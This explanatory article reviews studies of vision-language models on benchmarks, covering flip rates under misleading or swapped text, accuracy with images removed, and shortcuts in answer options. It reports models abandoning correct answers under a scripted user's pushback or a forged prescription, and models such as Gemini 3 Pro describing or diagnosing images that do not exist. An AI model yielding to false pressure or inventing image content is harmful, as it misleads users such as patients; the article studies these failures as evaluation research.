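# Accuracy and fragility in multimodal benchmarks: do the highest-scoring models flip most easily under misleading text?

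## Accuracy, misleading text and missing images: the background

A vision-language model, or multimodal model, is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, as well as smaller open models such as Qwen-VL and MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine. Developers and buyers compare these systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about images with known answers. Since 2025, several research groups have altered benchmark questions to see how the scores would change. Some found that high-ranking models switched from correct to wrong answers when a false sentence accompanied the image, or kept most of their score with no image at all. High accuracy and this sort of fragility may really go together, or the apparent link may come from the small number of models and tests studied so far.

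### How a model gets its score

A typical benchmark item has an image, a question, a few answer options and a correct answer. The tester gives the model the image, question and options, then compares its choice with the correct answer. The model's baseline accuracy is the share of questions it gets right before anyone changes the items. Random guessing would average 20% with five options and 50% with two, so a score of 60% is respectable in the first case but poor in the second.

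Some benchmarks are not multiple choice. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about things people infer at a glance from a photograph or video clip, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words, and another model grades the answers against a checklist. The leaderboard ranks 25 models from eight vendors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores highest at 53.6%, while people score 93.1%.

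Mohammad and Younis (2026) point out in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* that people usually choose a vision-language model from a leaderboard, but a leaderboard ranks models in the same order for every use. Human scores need similar care. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 benchmark papers, found that 52 reported no human score, and then tested people themselves. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked.

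### One question in four versions

In an invented example, a model is given a chest X-ray that shows a pneumothorax on the right side, meaning that air has leaked in around the lung and the lung has collapsed. The text beside the image is: "A tall, thin man of 24 has had sudden pain in the right side of his chest since this morning. Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax? Yes or no." The model correctly answers yes. This is the original version of the question, and the answer counts as one right answer in the model's baseline accuracy.

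The tester now adds the line "Radiology report: both lungs fully expanded, no pneumothorax." This is misleading text, which is added or swapped text that points to a wrong answer while the image still supports the right one. The test is a conflict test because the text and image support different answers and the tester takes the image as correct. If the model switches from yes to no, it has flipped, meaning its answer to the same question changed after the input changed.

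The negative flip rate is the share of answers correct at baseline that become wrong after the input is changed. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) used it in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* when they gave models one patient's X-ray with another patient's report. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right at baseline and 20 right after a false note is added to each. At least 60 of the 80 right answers have flipped, so the negative flip rate is at least 75%. It is higher if some of the 20 were wrong at baseline.

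Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoided that uncertainty in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* by keeping only 920 questions that all eleven of their models answered correctly, so every later error was a negative flip. One question is about the position of the highest bird in a picture. The bird is flying, but the false text states that it is sitting, using plain repetition, argument, a claim of expertise or an appeal to emotion.

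Treating the image as correct is a convention that is open to objection. A junior doctor might reasonably doubt her own reading of an X-ray when a signed report contradicts it, but deferring to the report would count as an error in a conflict test. Restrepo and colleagues defend the convention for radiology, arguing that the image is the primary evidence and the report is an interpretation of it.

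**No image.** In the image-removal test, the model gets the same text with a blank picture or no picture instead of the X-ray. It may well answer yes again, since sudden one-sided chest pain in a tall, thin young man is a textbook presentation of pneumothorax. Text-only accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right this way, and the retained share is text-only accuracy divided by baseline accuracy. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call this ratio the mirage score, and the four leading models they tested kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy falls from 53.6% to 6.6% without the pictures, a retained share of about 12%.

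The unchanged-answer rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong, with and without the image. It can differ considerably from the retained share. A model that gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right with the image and 60 right without it has a retained share of 0.75, but its unchanged-answer rate could be anything from 40% to 80%, depending on how many of the 60 are also among the 80.

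Guessing inflates the retained share. In the example just given, coin tosses would get 50 answers right, so the model scored 10 above chance without the image and 30 above chance with it, and the corrected share is a third. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this correction in *Same Reward, Different Skills* by subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. For one small Qwen model, the raw shares were nearly equal, at 0.83 on the visual-perception benchmark BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams. The corrected shares were 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse.

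Refusals, by contrast, lower scores when images are missing. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images on 175 medical questions that clinicians had judged to need them, far below the 20% expected from guessing. It often declined to answer, which is sensible but counts as an error.

Finally, the tester restores the X-ray, removes the false note and rewords the question as "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses the same pair of terms. Its paraphrase flip rate is the share of questions on which at least one rewording with the same meaning changes the answer. Because a single changed answer is enough, the number of rewordings per question matters when comparing studies. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, four rewordings would give a paraphrase flip rate of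 about 19%.

A low flip rate is a good sign only if the model is using the image. A program that answered yes to everything would never flip, whatever the wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan saw a milder case in the MedGemma family, where the larger model changed its answers less often than the smaller one both when the wording changed and when a gray rectangle replaced the X-ray.

### Shortcuts, and the early years of guessing

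The young man's chest pain is a shortcut, a pattern in a test that yields right answers without the skill the test is meant to measure. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia without reading the X-ray, because cough and fever often accompany pneumonia in the training data. Doctors rely on that association daily, and a model isn't wrong to learn it. The problem is that people then read the model's score as a measure of how well it interprets X-rays. Memorized answers can also be a shortcut, since many benchmark questions are online and may be in the training data.

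Models have been able to answer some visual questions without the image since the task began. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) compared a model that received both image and question with a version that received only the question. On DAQUAR, an early set of questions about indoor scenes, the full model scored 19.43% and the question-only version 17.15%. People who guessed without the images scored 7.86%, so the question-only model had learned more about the dataset's typical answers than common sense could supply. *VQA* (2015) also introduced a much larger dataset. A question like "What color is the banana?" can often be answered without the image, and question-only models got about 48% of the dataset's open-ended questions right.

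In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported how often common answers were correct regardless of the image. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image scored 87%, because the question writers could see the image and seldom asked about things that were not in it.

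VQA v2, the 2017 edition of the VQA dataset, was designed to make questions harder to answer without the image. For each question, workers looked through 24 images similar to the original for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A program that receives only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong. The best model of the time, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old test and 54.2% on the new one.

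After training on the balanced data, a question-only model still scored 43.0%, against 59.1% for the best model with images. The workers had found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, since pictures of some things, such as a banana of another color, are hard to find. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) therefore re-split the data so that the usual answer to each type of question differed between training and test.

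### Two hypotheses

Both the false note and the missing image bear on text reliance, which means how far the text, and not the image, determines a model's answers. The claim that accurate models are fragile can draw on either, and it is really two claims:

1. More accurate models are flipped more often by misleading text.
2. More accurate models more often give the same answer without the image.

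Neither hypothesis implies the other. A model could read every X-ray correctly, guess at random when it has no X-ray, and repeat whatever any note asserts. On yes/no questions, its baseline accuracy would be 100% and it would give the same answer without the image about 50% of the time, yet every false note would flip its answer. A second model could read X-rays equally well and disregard notes that contradict them, but guess from the patient's history when the image is missing. It might give the same answer 80% of the time without the image, and no false note would ever flip it. If all accurate models were like the first, the results would fit hypothesis 1 and give hypothesis 2 no support. If they were all like the second, the results would fit hypothesis 2 and give hypothesis 1 no support.

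Real models show the same gap between getting an answer from the text and keeping it. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked each model 4,500 questions without images, then showed it pictures of rare but real scenes that contradict the expected answer. Of the questions each model had got wrong without the picture, GPT-5.5 kept its first answer on 26%, and the smallest model in the study kept its first answer on 72%. The models were misled by what is usually true rather than by false text, so these figures are weak evidence of how they would treat a false report.

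*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test by comparing the same model's answers with and without images. The model answered 60 image questions from the Italian licensing examination for physicians, once with the real image and once with a white placeholder. On 38 of them it gave the same correct answer both times. The researchers then told it that three specialists agreed on a different option. If answers given without visual evidence were less stable, the model should have changed its placeholder answers more often. It changed 94.4% of its answers with the image and 98.1% without, which leaves little room for a difference to show. A second model, tested only on the 38 questions, is more informative because it resisted more often, changing 34.2% of its answers with the image and 36.8% without. With so few questions, the true difference could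 still be more than ten points. When the researchers only asked the first model whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% of its answers with the image and 51.8% without, so if anything its answers with the image were less stable.

*To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) compared six models and found that those least prone to describe findings absent from the image gave in most readily to a false expert opinion. Felizzi and colleagues note that this finding concerns differences between models, so it is compatible with any result about which answers a single model abandons under pressure.

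### Correlation across models

A correlation across models is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far models with high values on one quantity, such as baseline accuracy, also have high values on another, such as negative flip rate. At 1, the two always rise together. At −1, one always falls as the other rises. Near 0, knowing one helps little in guessing the other.

Most studies in this field compare between four and twenty models, which is very few for estimating a correlation. Mohammad and Younis tested whether models fooled by false text pasted into an image are also fooled by misleading scenery. Across 18 models, they found a correlation of −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20), which is consistent with anything from a strong inverse relation to a weak positive one.

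The models are also far from independent. Zhang and colleagues drew their eleven models from five families, and 21 of the 24 models in *Seeing is Believing* come from six. Half of the ten systems in the main results of Sadanandan and Behzadan are versions of MedGemma. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size agree more often, even on their wrong answers. If five related models are both accurate and easily misled, the cause may therefore be a single decision about training data. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) deals with this by averaging related versions of a base model into one group before computing any correlation. Under a similar rule, MedGemma-4B and its two fine-tuned versions in *PSF-Med* would count as one model.

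## Experiments that add false text to a correct image

The idea that accurate models are also fragile comes in large part from one experiment on chest X-rays. Restrepo and colleagues took 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiology reports. Half of the X-rays were labeled "no finding", and the other half had exactly one of five abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Eight models received each X-ray with its text and classified the chest as normal or abnormal.

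### The swapped reports

The researchers then replaced either the text or the X-ray in each pair. In the swapped-text condition, the X-ray and the correct answer stayed the same, but the text came from a patient with the opposite label. For example, a healthy chest X-ray might be paired with a description of pleural effusion. In the swapped-image condition, the text and the correct answer stayed the same, but the X-ray came from a patient with the opposite label. The models also did the task with only the text and with only the X-ray. All figures below are percentages, and the last column is the negative flip rate after the text swap.

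| Model | Baseline | Swapped text | Swapped image | Text only | Image only | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 18 | 82 | 83 | 67 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 17 | 82 | 83 | 68 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 81 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 62.1 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 79 | 26 | 74 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78 | 20 | 78 | 78 | 50 | – |
| MedGemma | 76 | 28 | 72 | 81 | – | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 75 | – | – | 79 | – | 62.3 |
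| Janus-Pro | 66 | – | – | – | – | 31.3 |

Restrepo and colleagues show the values marked with a dash only in a chart. With the text swapped, every model scored between 17% and 34%, well below chance. Swapping the image hardly changed the scores. In the swapped-image column, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the text, so GPT-5's 82% means that it still gave the text's answer about as often as before, although the X-ray now supported the opposite answer.

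Restrepo and colleagues write that the "strongest-performing models in the baseline condition were often among the most vulnerable". This is true of Gemini 3 Pro, which tied for the highest baseline accuracy and had the highest flip rate. But the pattern depends heavily on Janus-Pro, which was the least accurate model and flipped least. The other five flip rates in the table are within about six points of each other, and Llama 3.2, with 75% baseline accuracy, flipped slightly more often than GPT-5, with 83%. Janus-Pro's answers also changed a lot when the researchers only reworded the prompt, so they may not have depended much on the text or the image. The published flip rates are also lower than the accuracies imply. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, which means at least 78% of its correct answers must have flipped.

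A prompt that told the models to give the image priority over the report made no meaningful difference.

The main objection to this experiment is that its correct answers come from the radiology reports. Software produced the MIMIC-CXR labels by searching the reports for findings, so a model that relies on a report is agreeing with the source of the answer key. A model that only repeated the text's conclusion could score 83% at baseline and 17% after the swap, which is almost exactly what GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored. Their baseline accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well they read X-rays. Both scored 83% with no X-ray at all, and MedGemma and Llama 3.2 did better without it.

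The models may have been reasonable to follow the text. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the X-ray alone and 83% of the time from the text alone, so if the two disagree and nothing else is known, the text is more likely to be right. Following it led to errors here because the researchers had made the text wrong in every case.

It's less clear how much of the answer the text contained. Restrepo and colleagues call it the radiology report in some places and the clinical indication or history (the reason for the scan and the patient's background) in others. If the models had received full reports, GPT-5 should presumably have recovered more than 83% of the labels, because a much simpler program had extracted them from those reports. Some of the texts probably didn't state the finding.

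*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment. It tested six open models by swapping text and images for 10,000 chest X-rays and for 2,000 eye scans with clinical notes, which the models had to check for glaucoma. Text swaps did far more damage than image swaps there too, and the models were often confident in their wrong answers. The eye scan results make it less likely that the effect is specific to chest radiology. The flip rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, because the earlier study divides the number of flips by all cases.

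### Starting from a correct reading of the image

A tester can avoid many of the problems with the answer key by first finding questions that the model answers correctly from the image alone. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, using 945 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a diagnostic quiz with five options per question. GPT-4V Turbo, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in April 2023, answered 348 correctly without any description of the patient.

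The researchers had selected those 348 because the model diagnosed them correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. When they gave it the same 348 with a wrong diagnosis suggested by a fictional colleague, accuracy fell to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's diagnosis 68% of the time. In a separate trial, they added a made-up patient history that suggested a wrong disease, and accuracy fell to 6.8%. The history may have lowered accuracy more than the colleague's suggestion because it supplied symptoms that the model could reason from.

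The model is now outdated, but the design clearly improves on the swapped reports because the correct diagnoses came from the journal rather than from the accompanying text. The study also shows why a model might learn to rely on text. With the cases as published, GPT-4V Turbo scored 37% from the image alone, 48% from the text alone and 63% from both. Its accuracy rose steadily with the length of the text, but the accuracy of the people who took the quiz did not.

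However, starting from correct answers does not remove lucky guesses. If GPT-4V Turbo had known some of the answers and picked at random among the five options for the rest, about two fifths of its 348 correct answers would have been luck. Real models don't guess so evenly, and the true share could be much lower. Still, abandoning a guess when a colleague offers an opinion is not a meaningful sign of fragility.

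Guessing is a larger problem in *MC-CXR*, which is otherwise the most careful of these tests. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, selected 240 chest X-rays and asked ten models to choose among twelve labels, such as pneumonia, edema or no finding. For each model they kept the cases it got right from the X-ray alone, and then added further material of five kinds:

- the clinical indication;
- an earlier report;
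- a preliminary note, meaning a draft reading of the current X-ray;
- an earlier X-ray;
- an arrow drawn on the current X-ray.

Each kind of text has a truthful and a misleading version. A radiologist wrote the misleading versions by changing the original to indicate a specific wrong finding, leaving details such as location and severity unchanged.

The radiologist also checked the original labels against the X-rays and overruled them in 26 of the 240 cases. The labels come from the same collection that Restrepo and colleagues used, so about a tenth of the "correct" answers in the swapped-report experiment may also be wrong.

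The table below gives average percentages across the ten models. The first two columns are negative flip rates, and the third is the share of misled answers that matched the finding the false material suggested.

| Added material | Truthful version | Misleading version | Landed on the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical indication | 31.3 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier report | 28.1 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
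| Preliminary note | 13.3 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2 | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| Arrow | 42.4 | 61.7 | 16.5 |

Few other conflict tests have a similar column for truthful text, and it changes the interpretation of the other results. A patient's real earlier report overturned 28.1% of correct answers and a rewritten one overturned 60.9%, so only about 33 points can be attributed to the false content. For clinical indications, the difference is just 14 points. The subtraction is rough because the patient's chest may have changed since the earlier report, and some flips under truthful text may be reasonable responses to outdated findings.

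Misleading pictures also overturned many answers, but across all models only 17.6% of the errors after misleading pictures matched the suggested finding, compared with 74.6% after misleading text. Lee and colleagues interpret this gap cautiously because nobody had checked whether an arrow or an old X-ray conveyed the wrong finding as plainly as a sentence does.

From the X-rays alone, Llama 3.2 scored 8.3%, the same as guessing among twelve labels, and Gemma 3 scored 9.2%, so their flips mean very little. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4%, and the best model, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a small Nvidia model for chest X-rays, scored 35.8%. The gap between text and pictures was nearly as wide among models that scored at least 20%, so the weakest models don't fully explain it.

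The order of the models also bears on the remark by Restrepo and colleagues. NV-Reason-CXR-3B read the X-rays best and also had the highest accuracy under all three kinds of misleading text. With a false preliminary note, it still scored 20.4% over the 240 cases, while GPT-5.5 fell to 10.8%. One model is weak evidence, but the best image reader here was not the easiest to mislead. The link between accuracy and fragility can look quite different when the baseline measures vision than when it mostly measures reading text.

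### What the false text has to contain

In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used four general multiple-choice benchmarks, keeping the image, question and options fixed and changing only an accompanying text. One version contradicted the image but favored no option. Another contradicted the image and described a particular wrong option without naming it. They also tested passages that were true but beside the point, and passages unrelated to both the image and the question.

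Text that described a wrong option did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 53.1%, and the wrong answers concentrated on that option. The text seems to mislead models because it offers a specific alternative. The researchers chose the option at random and matched the text's length to that of a truthful text, so an especially tempting option or a longer text is unlikely to explain the result.

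When a question has only two answers, as with the swapped reports, any text that contradicts the correct answer automatically supports the wrong one. A normal-or-abnormal question is therefore close to the most favorable setting for misleading text, and its flip rate should not be compared directly with one from a test with five or twelve options.

The source of the false claim matters too, and its effect varies by model. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models 400 yes/no questions about medical scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed with it for up to ten turns. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a picture of a fabricated prescription with the wrong answer in the diagnosis box. The models gave up 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers, mostly at the first or second objection. Qwen3-VL-8B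 gave up 54.1% and MedGemma-4B gave up 99.6%.

Attaching the same prescription raised one model's flip rate and lowered another's. When the user insisted without claiming any authority, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flipped on 45.9% of its correct answers and Qwen3-VL-8B on about 60%. With the prescription attached, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flipped on 89.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B on 48.1%. The prescription was a crude template with placeholder names, yet it reversed which model flipped less often, so a ranking of models by fragility can evidently depend on such details.

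Ahmed and colleagues controlled for lucky guesses better than the other studies. They asked each question six times in the same way and repeated the analysis using only the questions that the model had answered correctly every time. The significant effects of the prescription on these two models remained. They also ran the conversations on questions that a model had got wrong, with the user supporting its wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B switched to the correct answer, contradicting the user, in 47% of cases without the prescription and 70% with it. The forged prescription apparently made this model look at the scan again, or at least rely on it more.

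### GPT-5.1 and the ice cream in the microwave

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired each of 499 AI-generated pictures of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, with a sentence describing the ordinary scene that the picture did not show. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9%, which is the most dramatic figure for a recent general model and the one that requires the most careful interpretation.

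It had scored only 26.3% without an added sentence, so the misleading text lowered its accuracy by about 18 points and did not cause most of its errors. Several other models also had low accuracy without the text, ranging from 8.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 56.3% for Gemini 2.5.

The questions are part of the problem. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote them so that common sense would suggest an answer, and many ask what is typical. One asks what food people usually heat in a microwave. The official answer is ice cream, because the picture shows it, but "leftovers" is a good answer to the question as written. Another asks which utensil is typical for eating soup, and the official answer is a fork.

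When Lai and Huang replaced the false sentence with a true description of the picture, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 26.3% to 17.8%. This also suggests that the model was often answering the general question, because a true description should help a model that is trying to report what the picture shows. The researchers checked that their automatic grader applied the official answers consistently, but no human independently checked those answers against the pictures.

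The other five models were more accurate with the false sentence than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 8.6% to 52.3%. But the prompt with the false sentence also included an instruction, absent from the image-only prompt, to prefer the image if the two conflicted. That instruction may have helped these models by making clear that the question was about the picture. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of the false text with the effect of a clearer question.

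The result also depends on the source of the false sentences. Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new ones for 100 of the pictures, and GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on these, so 7.9% should not be quoted as its accuracy under misleading text in general. The comparison between models on the original sentences is more informative. GPT-5.1 adopted the false claim in 92.0% of cases, Gemini 2.5 in 29.3% and Qwen3-Instruct in 14.2%. Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Instruct were also the most accurate without text, which is again the reverse of what Restrepo and colleagues observed.

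### Seeing, answering and deferring

Because the image stays the same in all these experiments, a large rise in errors after adding a false sentence is good evidence that the sentence caused the rise. The model may still have correctly identified what was in the image.

Lai and Huang tested this by splitting the task into two calls. GPT-5.1 first described the picture without access to the false sentence. It then received the description and the sentence, with instructions to favor a confident description if the two conflicted. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 84.2%. It still reached 63.7% when the first call included the false sentence, so the model could often extract the relevant detail from the picture despite the falsehood. Describing the picture first was not enough by itself, since a two-call version without the instruction to favor the visual description reached only 11.8%.

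The conversations about medical scans support the same conclusion. In 915 of the 3,232 conversations that included a forged prescription, the model rejected the prescription as evidence and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of those 915 it later switched. Qwen2.5-VL-7B sometimes rejected the prescription and switched in the same reply. Asked about a scan that showed two kidneys, it said the prescription did not change what the scan showed, then gave the prescription's answer. Counting flips alone would suggest that the prescription had fooled the model, even though the reply had rejected it.

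Instructions can also change the result substantially. Restrepo and colleagues found that an image-first prompt did not help, and Lee and colleagues found the same when they told GPT-5.5 that the current X-ray was the primary evidence. But a prompt that told GPT-5.5 what to do when the text disagreed with the image cut its flips from 76.7% to 41.1% under a false preliminary note, and from 54.8% to 37.0% under a false earlier report. The trial was small, with 73 cases and one model, but it suggests that a flip rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, and that models may need an explicit rule for conflicts more than a general reminder to look at the image.

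A conflict test measures how much accuracy a model loses by deferring to false text, but not how much it gains by deferring to true text. The paired design of *MC-CXR* allows a rough comparison of the two. Averaged over the ten models and all 240 cases, accuracy was 23.7% from the X-ray alone, 66.2% with a truthful preliminary note and 9.3% with a false one. On those averages, adding notes would raise accuracy as long as more than about a quarter of them were truthful. That threshold can't be applied to a real hospital, because the benchmark's false notes are deliberate and its truthful ones contain the answer. A doctor may also mind a model overturning a correct reading far more than failing to correct a wrong one. Still, whether a high flip rate is a serious defect depends on how often the accompanying text is wrong in practice, which none of these experiments measured.

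## Experiments that remove the image

In the swapped-report experiment, GPT-5 was as accurate without the chest X-rays as with them. This might happen only on tests whose answer keys come from radiology reports. When other researchers removed the images from tests with different answer keys, models kept between about a tenth and nearly all of their accuracy. These results are relevant to the second hypothesis, that more accurate models more often give the same answer without the image.

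### How much accuracy survives

Gu and colleagues gave six models 1,141 questions from the medical journal *JAMA* and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each question combines a short patient description with one or more images, such as a scan or a skin photograph. The table gives each model's accuracy with and without the images, followed by its retained share, all in percent.

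| Model | JAMA, with | JAMA, without | Retained | NEJM, with | NEJM, without | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 96 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 88 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 81 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 98 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 83 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 97 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 98 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38.2 | 32.6 | 85 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 76 |

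DeepSeek-VL2's NEJM score with images comes from a larger set of 947 questions, so its retained share there is approximate.

GPT-5 lost 13.3 points on NEJM when the images were removed, but only 3.7 on JAMA. Gu and colleagues had three clinicians rate each benchmark, and the clinicians judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text. A good doctor would presumably also keep much of her JAMA score without the images. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 reads images badly, though it is good evidence that JAMA is a poor test of image reading.

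Asadi and colleagues found similar retention across a wider range of subjects. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on three medical and three general benchmarks, two of which used video. Without the images, the models kept an average of 60% of their accuracy on one benchmark and 99% on another, with the other benchmarks in between and the medical ones toward the top. Guessing probably accounts for some of this, since the medical benchmark VQA-RAD consists of yes/no questions about radiology images.

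On other tests, models lose nearly all their accuracy without the images. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had models answer in their own words. Six small open models got 40–69% of the original questions right with the images and 5–9% without them, a retained share of 10–15%. Without images, they also scored below 10% on four sets of harder questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about the same images. Because of the cost, the researchers didn't run the leading commercial models without images. GPT-6 Astra's retained share of about 12% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which also uses free-form answers, suggests that a much stronger model can lose nearly all its accuracy too.

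Seven open models also dropped to about chance when the photographs were removed from POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 94–98% with the photographs and 50–57% without them. The models therefore kept 51–61% of their original accuracy, even though six of the seven scored within a percentage point of the 50% expected from guessing. After subtracting those 50 points from both scores, no model kept more than about 16%.

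### Where the right answers come from

The patient's description is a less likely explanation for some of the NEJM results. Gu and colleagues' clinicians judged that 175 of the NEJM questions needed the image, and the text of these questions is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on them with the images and 37.7% without, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. Without the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about the same as GPT-5.

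Because the questions contain so little text, the answer options are the most likely source of clues. The researchers replaced one to four of the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the image was 20.0%, exactly chance. With the image, it rose to 90.9%, because the image makes unrelated diagnoses easy to rule out.

The original options could have helped in at least two ways. A model may have memorized a question and recognized it from its options, or the options alone may have revealed the answer. For example, if an editor picks wrong answers that resemble the right one, the right one may be the option that has most in common with the rest. Replacing the wrong options removes both clues, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

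Shuffling the original options is a more specific test of memory, because a model might have memorized the position of the answer. Without images, shuffling lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, but this is a loss of only ten questions, and o4-mini's score didn't change.

Asadi and colleagues provide the most striking demonstration that a model can use clues in the wording of questions. They trained a text-only Qwen model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model has 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. On questions held back from training, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The Qwen model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions.

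The comparison is uneven, since the small model was trained on a huge number of questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had no such practice. It shows that the wording of ReXVQA contains enough clues for a model to outscore radiologists without an X-ray, but not that GPT-5 or Gemini uses those clues. A multimodal model trained on the ReXVQA training set may still learn to use these clues faster than it learns to read X-rays.

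Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, looked for such clues in 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They replaced each image with one from another question instead of leaving it out. They argue that a blank picture is unlike the inputs a model normally receives and may cause erratic behavior, whereas a random photograph is a normal input. But a random photograph can also mislead the model. For the main results, three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters voted on each answer.

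With the right question and the wrong image, the models beat a random baseline by 35 points on AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and by 11 points on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions. The random baseline was their score when both the image and the question came from elsewhere. Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both the image and the question for the models to score much above this baseline. Even those four were uneven. On one, built from everyday photographs in the COCO collection, the models scored 54% on questions about relative location with the wrong image, against a random baseline of 32%.

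Benchmark designers can also remove one shortcut and leave another. On MMBench, a general benchmark, the models beat the random baseline by 41 points when given the correct image but a question from a different item. They could infer the original question from the options, or at least tell which option matched the picture. Low text-only accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a model had to combine the picture with the question.

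The answer options probably explain much of the gap between these results and the near-total collapse in accuracy that Singla and colleagues observed. Some of their images came from AI2D, but their models had no options to choose from and rarely found the answer. The comparison is rough because the models and question samples differ. Refusals may also account for some of the collapse.

### Refusals, guesses and imagined pictures

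GPT-4o's retained share of 56% on NEJM is the clearest case of refusals distorting the ratio. It refused so often that it answered only six of the 175 questions that need the image correctly. If all 175 are among the 743 questions in the full test, GPT-4o scored about 48% without images and 73% with them on the other 568. Its retained share on those 568 would be about 65%, still well below GPT-5's 90%. Refusals on the 175 therefore explain some of the difference between the two models, and GPT-4o may also have refused some of the other questions.

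Subtracting chance makes this problem worse. GPT-4o's corrected share on the 175 questions is negative, which makes no sense as a measure of text reliance. It would be better to report refusals separately and calculate accuracy without images only on the questions the model answered.

Asadi and colleagues left models less room to refuse. Their multiple-choice prompts told the model to select exactly one answer and to use the image, and also named the benchmark. They kept the same wording when they removed the images. Naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where they checked, which suggests that the model had learned something about those specific tests. Their retained shares therefore measure what models can do without images when the prompt encourages them to answer as usual.

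Models often describe missing images even when the prompt does not encourage them to. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images that did not exist, with no other instructions. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a complete Texas plate number when asked for the number on a license plate. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most of the models described the missing image without expressing doubt 90–100% of the time.

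Even a model that reads real images perfectly is a safety risk if it answers when the image is missing, because it may diagnose a patient's photograph that failed to upload. When asked 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or noticed that the image was missing. The models noticed missing images more often in their consumer apps than through the API that the researchers used, but mentioning an attachment in the prompt largely removed that advantage.

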